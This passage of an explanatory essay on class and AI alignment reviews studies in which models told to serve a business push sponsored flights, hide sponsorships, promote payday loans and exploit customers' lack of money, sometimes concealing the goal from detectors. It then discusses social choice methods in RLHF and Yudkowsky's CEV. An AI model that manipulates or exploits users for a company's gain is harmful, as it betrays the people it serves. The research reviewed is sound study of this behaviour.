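The second column averages the published rates across types of user and levels of reasoning. Of these five models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight but the most likely to hide a sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast was at the other extreme on both. The models therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from serving the company to serving the user.

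Wu and colleagues report some of their figures inconsistently. They write in their introduction that Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users 27% of the time, but give 0% in their results. They also give two different sets of rates for how often Claude Opus 4.5 raised a sponsored flight. These inconsistencies probably don't explain the large differences between the models with the highest and lowest rates, but small gaps between models mean little.

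A business customer cannot protect users just by telling the model to do so in the system prompt. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the user's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly all conditions, frequently more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the models were not weighing the two sides' interests consistently.

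### Rich users, poor users and payday loans

The models treated richer and poorer users differently. Wu and colleagues described some users as privileged and others as disadvantaged, mainly through their occupations. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged users 64% of the time and to disadvantaged users 49% of the time. The gap widened when models reasoned before answering.

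To investigate this, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted a statistical model to their choices. Let *s* be the price of the sponsored flight, *n* the price of the other flight, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The log-odds of a sponsored recommendation are then:

α + β(*n* − *s*)/*w* + γ*rs*

Here α measures the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β how much it responds to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth, and γ how much it responds to the company's commission. An extra $750 is 75% of the wealth of someone with $1,000 and 0.75% of the wealth of someone with $100,000. If β is positive, the extra cost therefore counts heavily against the sponsored flight for the first person and hardly at all for the second. Most models responded to the cost relative to the user's wealth,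 and fewer responded consistently to the commission.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten newer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern very clearly. With a commission of 1%, it recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time to a user with $500 and 93% of the time to a user with $200,000. GPT-3.5 followed the request to favour sponsors, but raising the company's commission to 20% changed the rates by at most 7 percentage points.

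On its own, this is weak evidence that models serve the rich. The models recommended the worse deal more often to people who could afford it, although the extra money went to the airline and the booking site and didn't help poorer users. Some models also recommended the expensive flight to people who could not afford it. When the user had too little money for either flight, models recommended the expensive one 31.5% of the time on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast, when it reasoned first, recommended it to disadvantaged users 93% of the time.

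Payday loans are short-term, high-cost loans that can trap people in debt. They harm mostly the poor, because hardly anyone else needs them. In their last experiment, Wu and colleagues had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice, and told the model to promote certain payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted them, while each of the other nine models tested suggested them at least 60% of the time. The instruction allowed them all to decline, since a predatory loan is rarely necessary for anyone's benefit.

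Maier and colleagues found even higher rates, 95.8% across their ten open-weight models and 100% for the two OpenAI models. But their program counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including warnings. They inspected 30 replies and concluded that this inflated the count by less than 2%. A sample of 30 is too small to support that, because even if it contained no warnings, the true error could easily be several times higher. Still, the error would have to be far larger to bring the rates close to Claude's.

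Their results for sponsored flights broadly support the original finding. The open-weight models averaged 47%, and all ten gave richer users the sponsored flight more often. The 47% depends on which model judged the replies, since other judges put the rate on the same replies at 65% or 71%. They also report reproducing α for GPT-3.5 almost exactly, with 0.81 against the original 0.86. This may be a coincidence, because their figure is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while the values Wu and colleagues published all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities.

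Maier and colleagues also tested short instructions that users could add to their requests. The most effective one told the model to list all flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable flight. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. Another instruction that told the model to pick the cheapest flight without asking for a table did nearly as well, at 2.4%, although the paper's title credits the table.

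A user can therefore defend herself easily if she knows she needs to. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching such tricks in schools and expect price-comparison sites to help too. They concede that neither would do much for someone who needs money today and asks a chatbot where to get it.

### When the customer says she is short of money

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models given a sales target by a business go beyond recommending a bad deal and exploit a customer's hardship. In one case, an airline customer who mentions that money is extremely tight must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a sales target, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline's instructions told it to get customers to take the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

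Jiang and colleagues built 540 such scenarios about housing, health, employment and other everyday matters. They first recorded which of two options each of 15 models preferred, then set the other option as the business's goal. Each customer mentioned either a difficulty or its opposite, such as having very little money or no money worries. Two other models judged whether each reply pushed the business's goal, and whether it used the customer's remark as a reason or as pressure to accept that option.

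The targeting effect is the increase in exploitative replies that the sales goal causes for customers who are short of money, minus the increase for otherwise identical customers who have plenty. Suppose the rate rises from 2% to 20% for the first group and from 2% to 9% for the second. The targeting effect is then 18 minus 7, or 11 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect that the sales goal has on all customers.

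Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the goal they were given. The Gemini models did so in 87% to 91% of replies, and the nine open-weight models in 54%, compared with 14% when they had no goal. Twelve models exploited distress or lack of money. In the open-weight models, the targeting effect was 10.4 points for people short of money and 6.7 points for people who said they were anxious. When the model was promised a reward of 100 points for a sale, these effects rose to 15.8 and 11.6 points. Replies to people with little money typically described the extra cost as a saving or an investment.

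The models targeted customers who lacked money, but they did not simply exploit whoever seemed weakest. The open-weight models exploited customers who said they understood little about the subject slightly less than those who said they understood it, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference.

GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the goal in at most 2.1% of replies whatever the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal fairly often but was *less* likely to exploit customers who were short of money. Developers can evidently build models that are harder for business customers to turn against users. They may not want to, because many of the businesses that pay for these models would like them to sell.

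Jiang and colleagues also asked whether an outsider who sees only the conversation could detect exploitation. This matters for a consumer group or a union, which will rarely see the system prompt. They trained detectors to distinguish exploitative sales talk from other sales talk, with 79% accuracy using the reply alone and 83% using the customer's message as well. Other detectors classified whether a push came from the business or from the model itself. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored about 95 when the business had not told the model to hide its goal. When the business had told the model to hide it, detectors trained only on openly stated goals scored 61, and only 53 on models they had not encountered in training. Training on hidden goals as well raised the score on unfamiliar models to 84.

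The customers were invented and each conversation had only one exchange, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would take the voucher. The goal was always the option the model had *not* preferred, so the rates describe cases where business and customer are already in conflict, not ordinary customer service.

Real advertising in AI products also looks rather different so far. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertisements in the public services that AI agents use to search or shop, and found them on only 0.57% of about 101,000 open servers. They could not test servers that require a login, so the true share may be higher. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements they examined were explicitly labelled. They also cite an audit that found ChatGPT displays advertisements separately, below the model's answer. This is much safer than the arrangement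 Wu and colleagues tested, but a company could change it.

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) warns that payments or a company's owners could bias a model's answers on political questions. None of these experiments tested that. Such bias would be harder to detect than bias in answers about flights, because a user can compare the prices of two flights but has no similar way to check whether an answer about trade unions favours employers.

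### Measuring class in models' answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 demographic groups on nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Models trained only to predict text were closest to people with lower incomes, while those that companies had also trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

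Those models are long out of date. The method also measures opinions, and a group's opinions can differ from its interests, as Hoy and Mager's experiment suggested. A model could express the same opinions as poor people about redistribution and still recommend a payday lender to them.

*SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for class prejudice. Each of its 240 questions requires a choice between two people described only by their class. One question is which of them an employer should hire for an important client-facing job, based on first impressions of their clothing. Refusing to choose counts as unbiased. Two researchers judged each of the 3,120 answers from 13 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one biased answer (0.42%), while Mistral's small model gave 81 (33.75%). Bias was most common in questions about lifestyle, at 25%, and rare in questions about education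 or crime.

The rates do not show which class benefits, because a model that always preferred the working-class candidate would also count as biased. The rate was 18.9% for upper class against upper-middle class, which are neighbours, and 10.6% for upper class against working class, which contradicts Kumar and colleagues' claim that bias is greatest between the classes furthest apart. The low scores may partly reflect how readily a model refuses an obviously improper question. An employer's screening program would be more likely to receive an address or a former job than the words "working class", and Kumar and colleagues note that such indirect clues drew biased answers without triggering a refusal.

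A model can also infer who the user is from the way she writes. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and added a question about medicine, law, government benefits, politics or pay to the end of each. The questions about pay included the person's qualifications, experience and location, so the recommended salary should not have depended on the earlier conversation. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White ones, and higher salaries to women than to men.

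A worker who gets a low recommendation before a negotiation could open with a low demand. But Kearney and colleagues report these differences by ethnicity, gender and age, so the differences are not evidence about class. The earlier conversations also differed in both subject and style, so it is unclear which the models were reacting to. A person who had just been discussing her retirement might get different advice for that reason.

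In an experiment on "overworked" AI agents, Hall and colleagues gave the agents repetitive work and harsh treatment, then asked for their political views. The agents became more critical of the system they worked under. The experiment measured what the agents said about work and politics, and an agent that expresses Marxist views may still serve the company's interests when it deals with customers.

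### Raters as workers

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the tuned models matched the opinions of groups that resembled the raters OpenAI had described in its research. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to ask who the raters are and how they work.

In the *Data Workers' Inquiry*, a project led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, people who label data, moderate content and train models have investigated their own workplaces since 2024, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, and published what they found. The project takes its name and method from Marx, who in 1880 wrote a questionnaire of about a hundred questions for French workers on their hours, pay and conditions. Its contributors describe low pay per task, unpaid time waiting for tasks, confidentiality agreements that make it risky to complain, and lasting distress from reviewing violent or sexual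 material.

Unpaid time between tasks makes the advertised rate misleading. Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for each comparison and completes 40 an hour, or $4 an hour. If she also spends 20 minutes looking for tasks for every hour of rating, she earns $3 an hour. She can earn more by judging faster, for instance by choosing the longer or more confident-sounding answer without checking it. The developer then trains the model on her hurried choices as if they were her considered preferences.

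These accounts come from people who chose to take part, so they don't show what the average rater earns. AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge specialised answers, and pay them far more. But both kinds of rater normally follow the company's guidelines on what makes an answer better. A rater who thinks the warehouse chatbot should tell packers about their right to compensation may have to mark down an answer that does so if the guidelines favour keeping to the subject of shifts.

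A developer pays raters partly to apply its standards instead of their own, so it doesn't follow that models reflect the raters' interests. Where the guidelines leave room for judgement, raters will sometimes disagree, and the developer has to combine their comparisons into a single score.

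## How conflicting preferences are merged into one objective

The usual way to turn raters' comparisons into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on their two scores:

P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If *a* scores 1 point more than *b*, it is 73%, and at 2 points more it is 88%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

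This method works well when careful raters would agree. If 60% of them think one summary of an article is more accurate than another, the other 40% have probably missed something, so their choices can reasonably be treated as errors. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats raters as interchangeable even when they disagree because they want different things. In that case, the 40% may be a different group with its own interests.

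### Pooled raters and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the effect of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the scoring model, such as who the rater is. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

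They proved that pooling comparisons from such raters ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option gets one point for every rival ranked below it. An option's average points per voter, divided by its number of rivals, equals the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that pairs are drawn at random with equal probability, and that each option can be given whatever score fits best.

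Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that also covers cases where some options come up more often than others. When the scores fit as well as possible, the average win rate they predict for each option must equal its actual average win rate. If it didn't, the developer could improve the fit by raising or lowering that option's score. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

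### One warehouse, three schedules

Suppose a developer is training an AI system to schedule warehouse shifts, and raters compare three kinds of schedule. Under A, the packers work fixed shifts. Under B, the system sets the shifts a week ahead based on expected orders. Under C, it can also change them on the day. Workers make up 60% of the raters and owners 40%. The workers want predictable hours. The owners like flexibility, but rank C below B because packers whose shifts keep changing tend to quit.

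| Schedule | Workers (60%) | Owners (40%) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | third | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |
| B | second | first | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| C | third | second | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

Schedule A beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda score. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these raters best are about 0 for B, −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C. They misrepresent every one of the comparisons:

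| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets the averages right, with A winning 60% of its comparisons and B winning 70% in both columns. But one score per schedule cannot reproduce the workers putting A first and the owners putting it last, so the fit gets the comparison between A and B wrong.

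The next stage of training can make the model propose B almost every time, even though B's lead is narrow. In the standard method, each option's probability after training is its probability before training multiplied by exp(β*r*), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger β means stronger training. If the model originally proposed the three schedules equally often, it would propose B 51% of the time with β at 1, and 95% of the time with β at 10.

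If the developer drops C from the comparisons, A wins by 60 to 40. C cannot win because everyone prefers B to it, but including it gives B extra points from the workers. A then wins only if workers make up more than two thirds of the raters. Adding near-copies of C raises this threshold. With *k* versions of C, each of which everyone ranks just below B, workers must make up more than (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) of the raters, or more than 90% with eight versions.

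So whoever picks the raters and the options can determine the choice between A and B, even without intending to. The language model usually writes the options, and Halpern and colleagues note that models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the outcome may depend on how many versions of C the model happened to write.

The Borda count tends to pick options that most people find acceptable, and B is nobody's last choice. A developer who wants to avoid infuriating either class could reasonably prefer the method for that reason. But if C is removed, B becomes the last choice of 60% of the raters, so B is a compromise only when C is also an option.

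How the data are prepared can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting scores to these majority choices ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. Schedule A wins two contests, B wins one and C none. Under this rule, the workers get their favourite schedule whenever their share exceeds half, and a minority has no influence on a contest it loses, however close the vote.

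Raters who know how the developer will combine their answers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the workers pretend to prefer C to B, A wins with 1.2 points against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. But if the owners expect this and claim to like C best, C wins with 1.4, although everyone would rather have B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards such strategic voting. Hired raters who follow a company's guidelines have little opportunity to coordinate like this, but a union or trade association that asked its members to rate an AI product's answers could do it more easily.

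### How much people care

The comparisons don't record how much better one schedule is than another. Suppose we could measure this as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each worker | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Benefit to each owner | 1 | 10 | 7 |

When each class is weighted by its share of the raters, A has a total benefit of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1, or 6.4, and B has 5.8, so a rule that adds up benefits picks A. A *maximin* rule, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible, picks B, because the lowest benefit is 3 under B and 1 under A. *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's benefits, is also higher under B. With six workers and four owners, it is 7.29 million for B and 1 million for A.

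| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| Head-to-head wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Weighted sum | 6.4 | 5.8 | 2.8 | A |
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | 0 | B |

Choosing between these rules is a moral decision. Adding up benefits means accepting that a large gain to one class can make up for a loss to another. Maximin rules this out, but it also ignores how many people are in each group, so it would pick B even if there were one owner and a thousand packers. The Borda count gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one if they occupy the same places in the ranking.

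The sum also requires a common scale. If an owner's 10 meant twice as much as a worker's 10, B would win by 9.8 to 6.8. Maximin depends on how well off people are to begin with, but the figures above measure only what each schedule adds to a person's life. If the owner's wealth already puts him at least 3 points ahead of the packers, the packers are the worst off under B, with 3, and maximin picks A. Whether maximin protects the poor can therefore depend on what the scores measure.

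Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover how options rank by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ordinary preference learning does get the ranking right when differences between raters affect every option in the same random way. Class conflict doesn't meet this condition, because being an owner lowers the value of A and raises the value of B.

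### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a sensible ranking for society. As Conitzer and colleagues set out, he required four things:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. Society's ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
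3. If everyone prefers A to B, so does society.
4. Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one particular person's strict preferences always become society's. The Borda count violates the fourth condition, as in the warehouse example, where C changed the order of A and B. Majority voting violates the second. If one third of people rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

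Conitzer and colleagues take the theorem to mean that society's ranking of two options must sometimes depend on what people think of other options. This is a milder conclusion than the one some people draw, that merging human preferences is hopeless. Many usable rules remain, but they can produce different winners. In their example with 23 voters and three options, each option wins under a different well-known rule.

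The theorem has limited bearing on class conflict. If society consisted of two classes, and everyone within each class ranked the options the same way, majority voting would never produce a cycle. It would reproduce the larger class's ranking, so the packers would win every vote in which they outnumbered the owners. The two sides in the warehouse want different things, and that conflict would remain even if every rule gave a consistent answer.

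The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by using more information than rankings. He assumed that each person's preferences about gambles and sure outcomes are consistent, as expected utility theory defines it, and that so are society's. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. He proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

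Harsanyi's theorem supports using a weighted sum, but it does not fix the weights, so it does not by itself favor A. In the warehouse example, the sum picks A only if the workers' total weight is above about 56%. A developer who counted the two classes equally would get B. Counting every person equally requires the further assumption that utility can be compared between people. One can also reject Harsanyi's assumptions about society. The economist Peter Diamond objected that it may be fairer to toss a coin between two people than to give one of them the prize outright, even if the sum of utilities is the same.

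Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities in a gamble. The AI researcher Andrew Critch dropped this assumption in 2017, when he studied agents that serve several principals with different beliefs. He showed that if no alternative to the agent's plan would look better to one principal without looking worse to another, each judging by their own beliefs, the agent must give more priority over time to whichever principal made better predictions.

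Suppose the owner and the packers jointly commission a scheduling system that initially gives their preferences equal weight. The packers think there is an 80% chance that flexible shifts will raise injuries, while the owner puts it at 20%. If injuries rise, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, so the packers have 80% of the influence. If they don't, the owner has 80%. Both sides like this arrangement beforehand because each expects to be right.

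Critch's result shows that a permanently equal compromise can be wasteful by the principals' own standards. But the side that predicts better gains influence over the system's goals as well as its factual assumptions. An owner with years of injury records will often predict better than his packers, and that advantage would give him more say over their working hours. The packers would benefit from asking for the records before agreeing to such a system.

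### What nearly everyone agrees on

Korinek and Balwit accept that there is no general way to merge everyone's preferences into a complete social ranking. They rely instead on widely shared rankings, which form a *partial ordering* that ranks some pairs of options but not others. Their examples include saving lives and not actively discriminating against minorities, which a small fraction of people may still oppose. They expect larger groups to agree on less.

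In the warehouse, the list has only one entry, because B over C is the only preference the two classes share. As with splits X and Y, the list doesn't rank the options the classes disagree about, so a socially aligned system may pick either A or B. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that the ordering doesn't determine what to do where society disagrees.

Somebody still has to choose a schedule. Korinek and Balwit suggest that in some areas, such as designing a new product, people agree to let operators decide. In others, they think political institutions have to resolve the conflict. Until those institutions act, a list that does not cover A and B leaves the decision with whoever already had the power to make it. Here that is the owner, who will probably choose B because he operates the system.

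Korinek and Balwit also describe rights as a way for society to record its partial agreement. A legal right to a week's notice of shifts would rule out C, which nobody wanted. A right to fixed hours would settle the choice in favour of A, but the classes disagree about whether that right should exist.

### Keeping the disagreement in view

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose their voting rule openly. They suggest that a jury rank the answers to each prompt, and that the developer combine these rankings by a stated rule before training the scoring model. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings for a representative sample of everyone the system will affect. In a warehouse with fifty packers and one owner, a representative sample would be 98% packers, and A would win even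 under the Borda count with C on the list. Conitzer and colleagues don't say which rule is right, but under their proposal the packers could at least see which one the company used.

The rule for combining ratings can also make it harder to gain by lying. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three evaluators who would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the ratings are averaged, the first evaluator can pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to his honest rating, by reporting 0 instead of 3. Using the median prevents this, because the result is 6 whether he reports 3 or 0.

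Others would rather not merge the preferences. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralistic alignment, which *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) summarises. An *Overton* model presents the range of reasonable answers. A *distributional* model gives each answer about as often as people in the population hold it. A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective on request.

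These ideas suit a chatbot that answers questions about politics or religion, because different users can receive different answers. They are less useful when one decision binds everyone. An Overton model could present the case for each schedule to the owner and the packers, but the warehouse would still have only one schedule. A distributional scheduler might pick A six weeks out of ten, so the workers would lose the predictable hours they wanted from A. If the scheduler is steerable, the owner will probably steer it.

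Kazeev and Phan object to a pluralism that includes everything people happen to want. They would set a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow differences only above it. This standard would prevent the scheduler from hiding injury figures, whichever class asked it to. It wouldn't help anyone choose between A and B if both are legal and the system describes both truthfully.

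Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to protect minorities directly. They proved that a model trained on a single score must fall short of what is best for a given group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. This is only a minimum, so the majority can also lose, as the workers did when B won. In one experiment, most raters wanted positive sentences and a minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced very positive sentences but did not favor short ones.

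Their alternative sorts raters into groups by their pattern of choices, learns a separate score for each group, and trains the model to maximise the score of whichever group is doing worst. They report that it worked better than existing methods on two language models. The method would detect a class conflict only if owners and workers rated differently. Applying maximin to scores learned from comparisons is also difficult because the developer has to decide where each group's zero point lies, and the raters' choices contain no information about it. For example, adding 3 to all the owners' scores would change none of their predicted choices, but it would switch the maximin winner from B to A.

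Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the more modest remedy of learning a range of likely scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters may disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary scoring model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick it. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When the same model used the whole range, the rate was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model's, so the benefit came from using the bottom of the range. Scoring answers this cautiously is itself a rather pessimistic rule for settling disagreements.

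### Unanimity, copies and cycles

Real scoring models have a further problem because they can't score each answer independently. They calculate all scores from features of the text with one set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that, with such models, Bradley-Terry scoring and a broad family of similar methods can rank one answer above another that every rater preferred. In the warehouse example, such a model could rank C above B. These methods can also fail to return the majority's ranking even when the model can represent it.

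The failure arises because the same weights must fit all the comparisons. In the proof, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the two answers differ by a tiny amount. Ranking them correctly hardly improves the overall fit, so the method ranks them in the wrong order to fit larger differences elsewhere. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated unanimity and majority rankings less often than Bradley-Terry scoring on both artificial and real preference data.

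In 2025 Procaccia and colleagues showed that giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others keeps the scores stable when near-copies appear. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer then has to define resemblance. The owners could argue that eight versions of C are different schedules, since each changes the packers' shifts at a different time of day.

*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the single score. The developer trains the model so that its answers do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons with those of any rival model. If one option beats all others, the model always picks it, so the warehouse gets A. If no option does because majority preferences form a cycle, the model chooses among the options at random in suitable proportions. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters nearly always choose what benefits them more, the worst-case loss of total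 benefit is at least about twice as large under standard RLHF as under the Nash method. No method that uses only one comparison per rater can improve on the Nash method's worst case by more than a negligible amount.

Asking each rater for slightly more comparisons would also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is, but one is not. So part of the difficulty comes from how companies collect data, and they could fix that part fairly cheaply. They could then apply any welfare rule, but they would still have to choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one.

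### The option that is not on the list

A class critic can object that all these methods merge preferences only about the options someone has supplied. The raters compared three ways for the owner's software to set the packers' hours, but nobody asked them whether the packers should own the warehouse and set their own hours. Smart and colleagues argue that even recent work on pluralistic alignment remains "fundamentally rooted in the orthodox economic framework". They mainly object to treating values as individual preferences, but a Marxist would extend the objection to property. On this view, even if a developer polled every worker in the world and used a flawless voting rule, the main source of the conflict would remain, because ownership would not change.

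The simplest reply is that scheduling software cannot transfer ownership of a warehouse. Even if every packer ranked common ownership first, the software couldn't bring it about, and the owner would presumably replace it. Questions of property are for legislatures, courts and wage negotiations. This seems right about the software's job, but it also means a company can't call the result fair to workers just because it combined everyone's preferences correctly.

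Social choice theory doesn't require such a short list of options, either. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using it to decide what objectives AI systems pursue and which systems people should build. Suppose the list also included D, under which the packers own the warehouse and elect the people who run the scheduler. The workers rank D first, the owners rank it last, and both groups keep the other options in the same order. D and B now tie on the Borda count with an average of 1.8 points per voter, while A has 1.6 and C has 0.8. D would win every head-to-head vote by 60 to 40. Adding ownership to the list could therefore change the result, but whether D won outright would depend on the voting rule. The critic can answer that developers' investors have little reason to allow D onto the list.

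Technical researchers can also reply that a cooperative would need their methods, because majority voting could give the packers who are parents the worst shifts every week. The critic can accept all this and still want ownership to change first, because the packers would then choose the rule and could replace whoever drew up the list of schedules.

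## What people would want if they knew more

Even if the packers chose the voting rule and the list of schedules, they could still vote for a schedule they would regret, because they had misjudged how it would affect them. Merging people's preferences doesn't correct such mistakes. Yudkowsky has proposed that a very powerful AI system should instead act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. For over a century, Marxists have made similar claims about what workers would want.

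### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

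Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive and corrects much more than factual errors. The AI system would model people's minds and work out what they would wish under certain conditions:

1. *They knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
2. *They thought faster.* With another week to think, Fred might find a much simpler way to reach a banana than the ropes and sticks he had planned to use.
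3. *They were more the people they wished they were.* Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing and hopes to outgrow. The system would leave this wish out.
4. *They had grown up further together.* The system would model people arguing with and influencing each other, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

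The system would then act only where the resulting wishes agree. People's corrected wishes would also determine which of their desires should count and whether to replace the procedure itself. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point for asking humanity what it wants, and he thought humanity might well choose a different system.

He names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. *Spread* means the result is unpredictable. *Muddle* means a person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would accept a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it, but she would not understand a long-distance one.

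### Where the wishes don't agree

In CEV, the strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky thinks a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might override a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wants the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the system should keep their options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

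Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that if nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings, the system should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone. If people's wishes agreed on nothing, Yudkowsky would suspect that the programmers had defined "would want" badly. He also considers a helper who has room to carry only one kind of juice for two people who want different kinds. The helper should look for a juice that both like and, if there isn't one, "flip a coin or something".

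Making it easier to block a change than to make one gives an advantage to people who are content with present arrangements. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem while writing the 2004 essay. He worried that his rules would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt, and suggested that a sufficiently strong agreement should be enough to rewrite the procedure entirely.

Even if the extrapolated people were perfectly informed, the outcome of a bargain between them would depend on what happens if they reach no deal. Yudkowsky had cited a scheme in which each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail, but in 2023 he accepted an objection to it from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed negotiations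 is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could take everything.

### Why all of humanity

Yudkowsky did not think the programmers deserved more influence than anyone else, and they would have moral blind spots too. He asked what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence, since they might have programmed it to promote glorious deaths in battle. People today could be making equally serious mistakes, and a fixed list of principles would preserve those mistakes forever.

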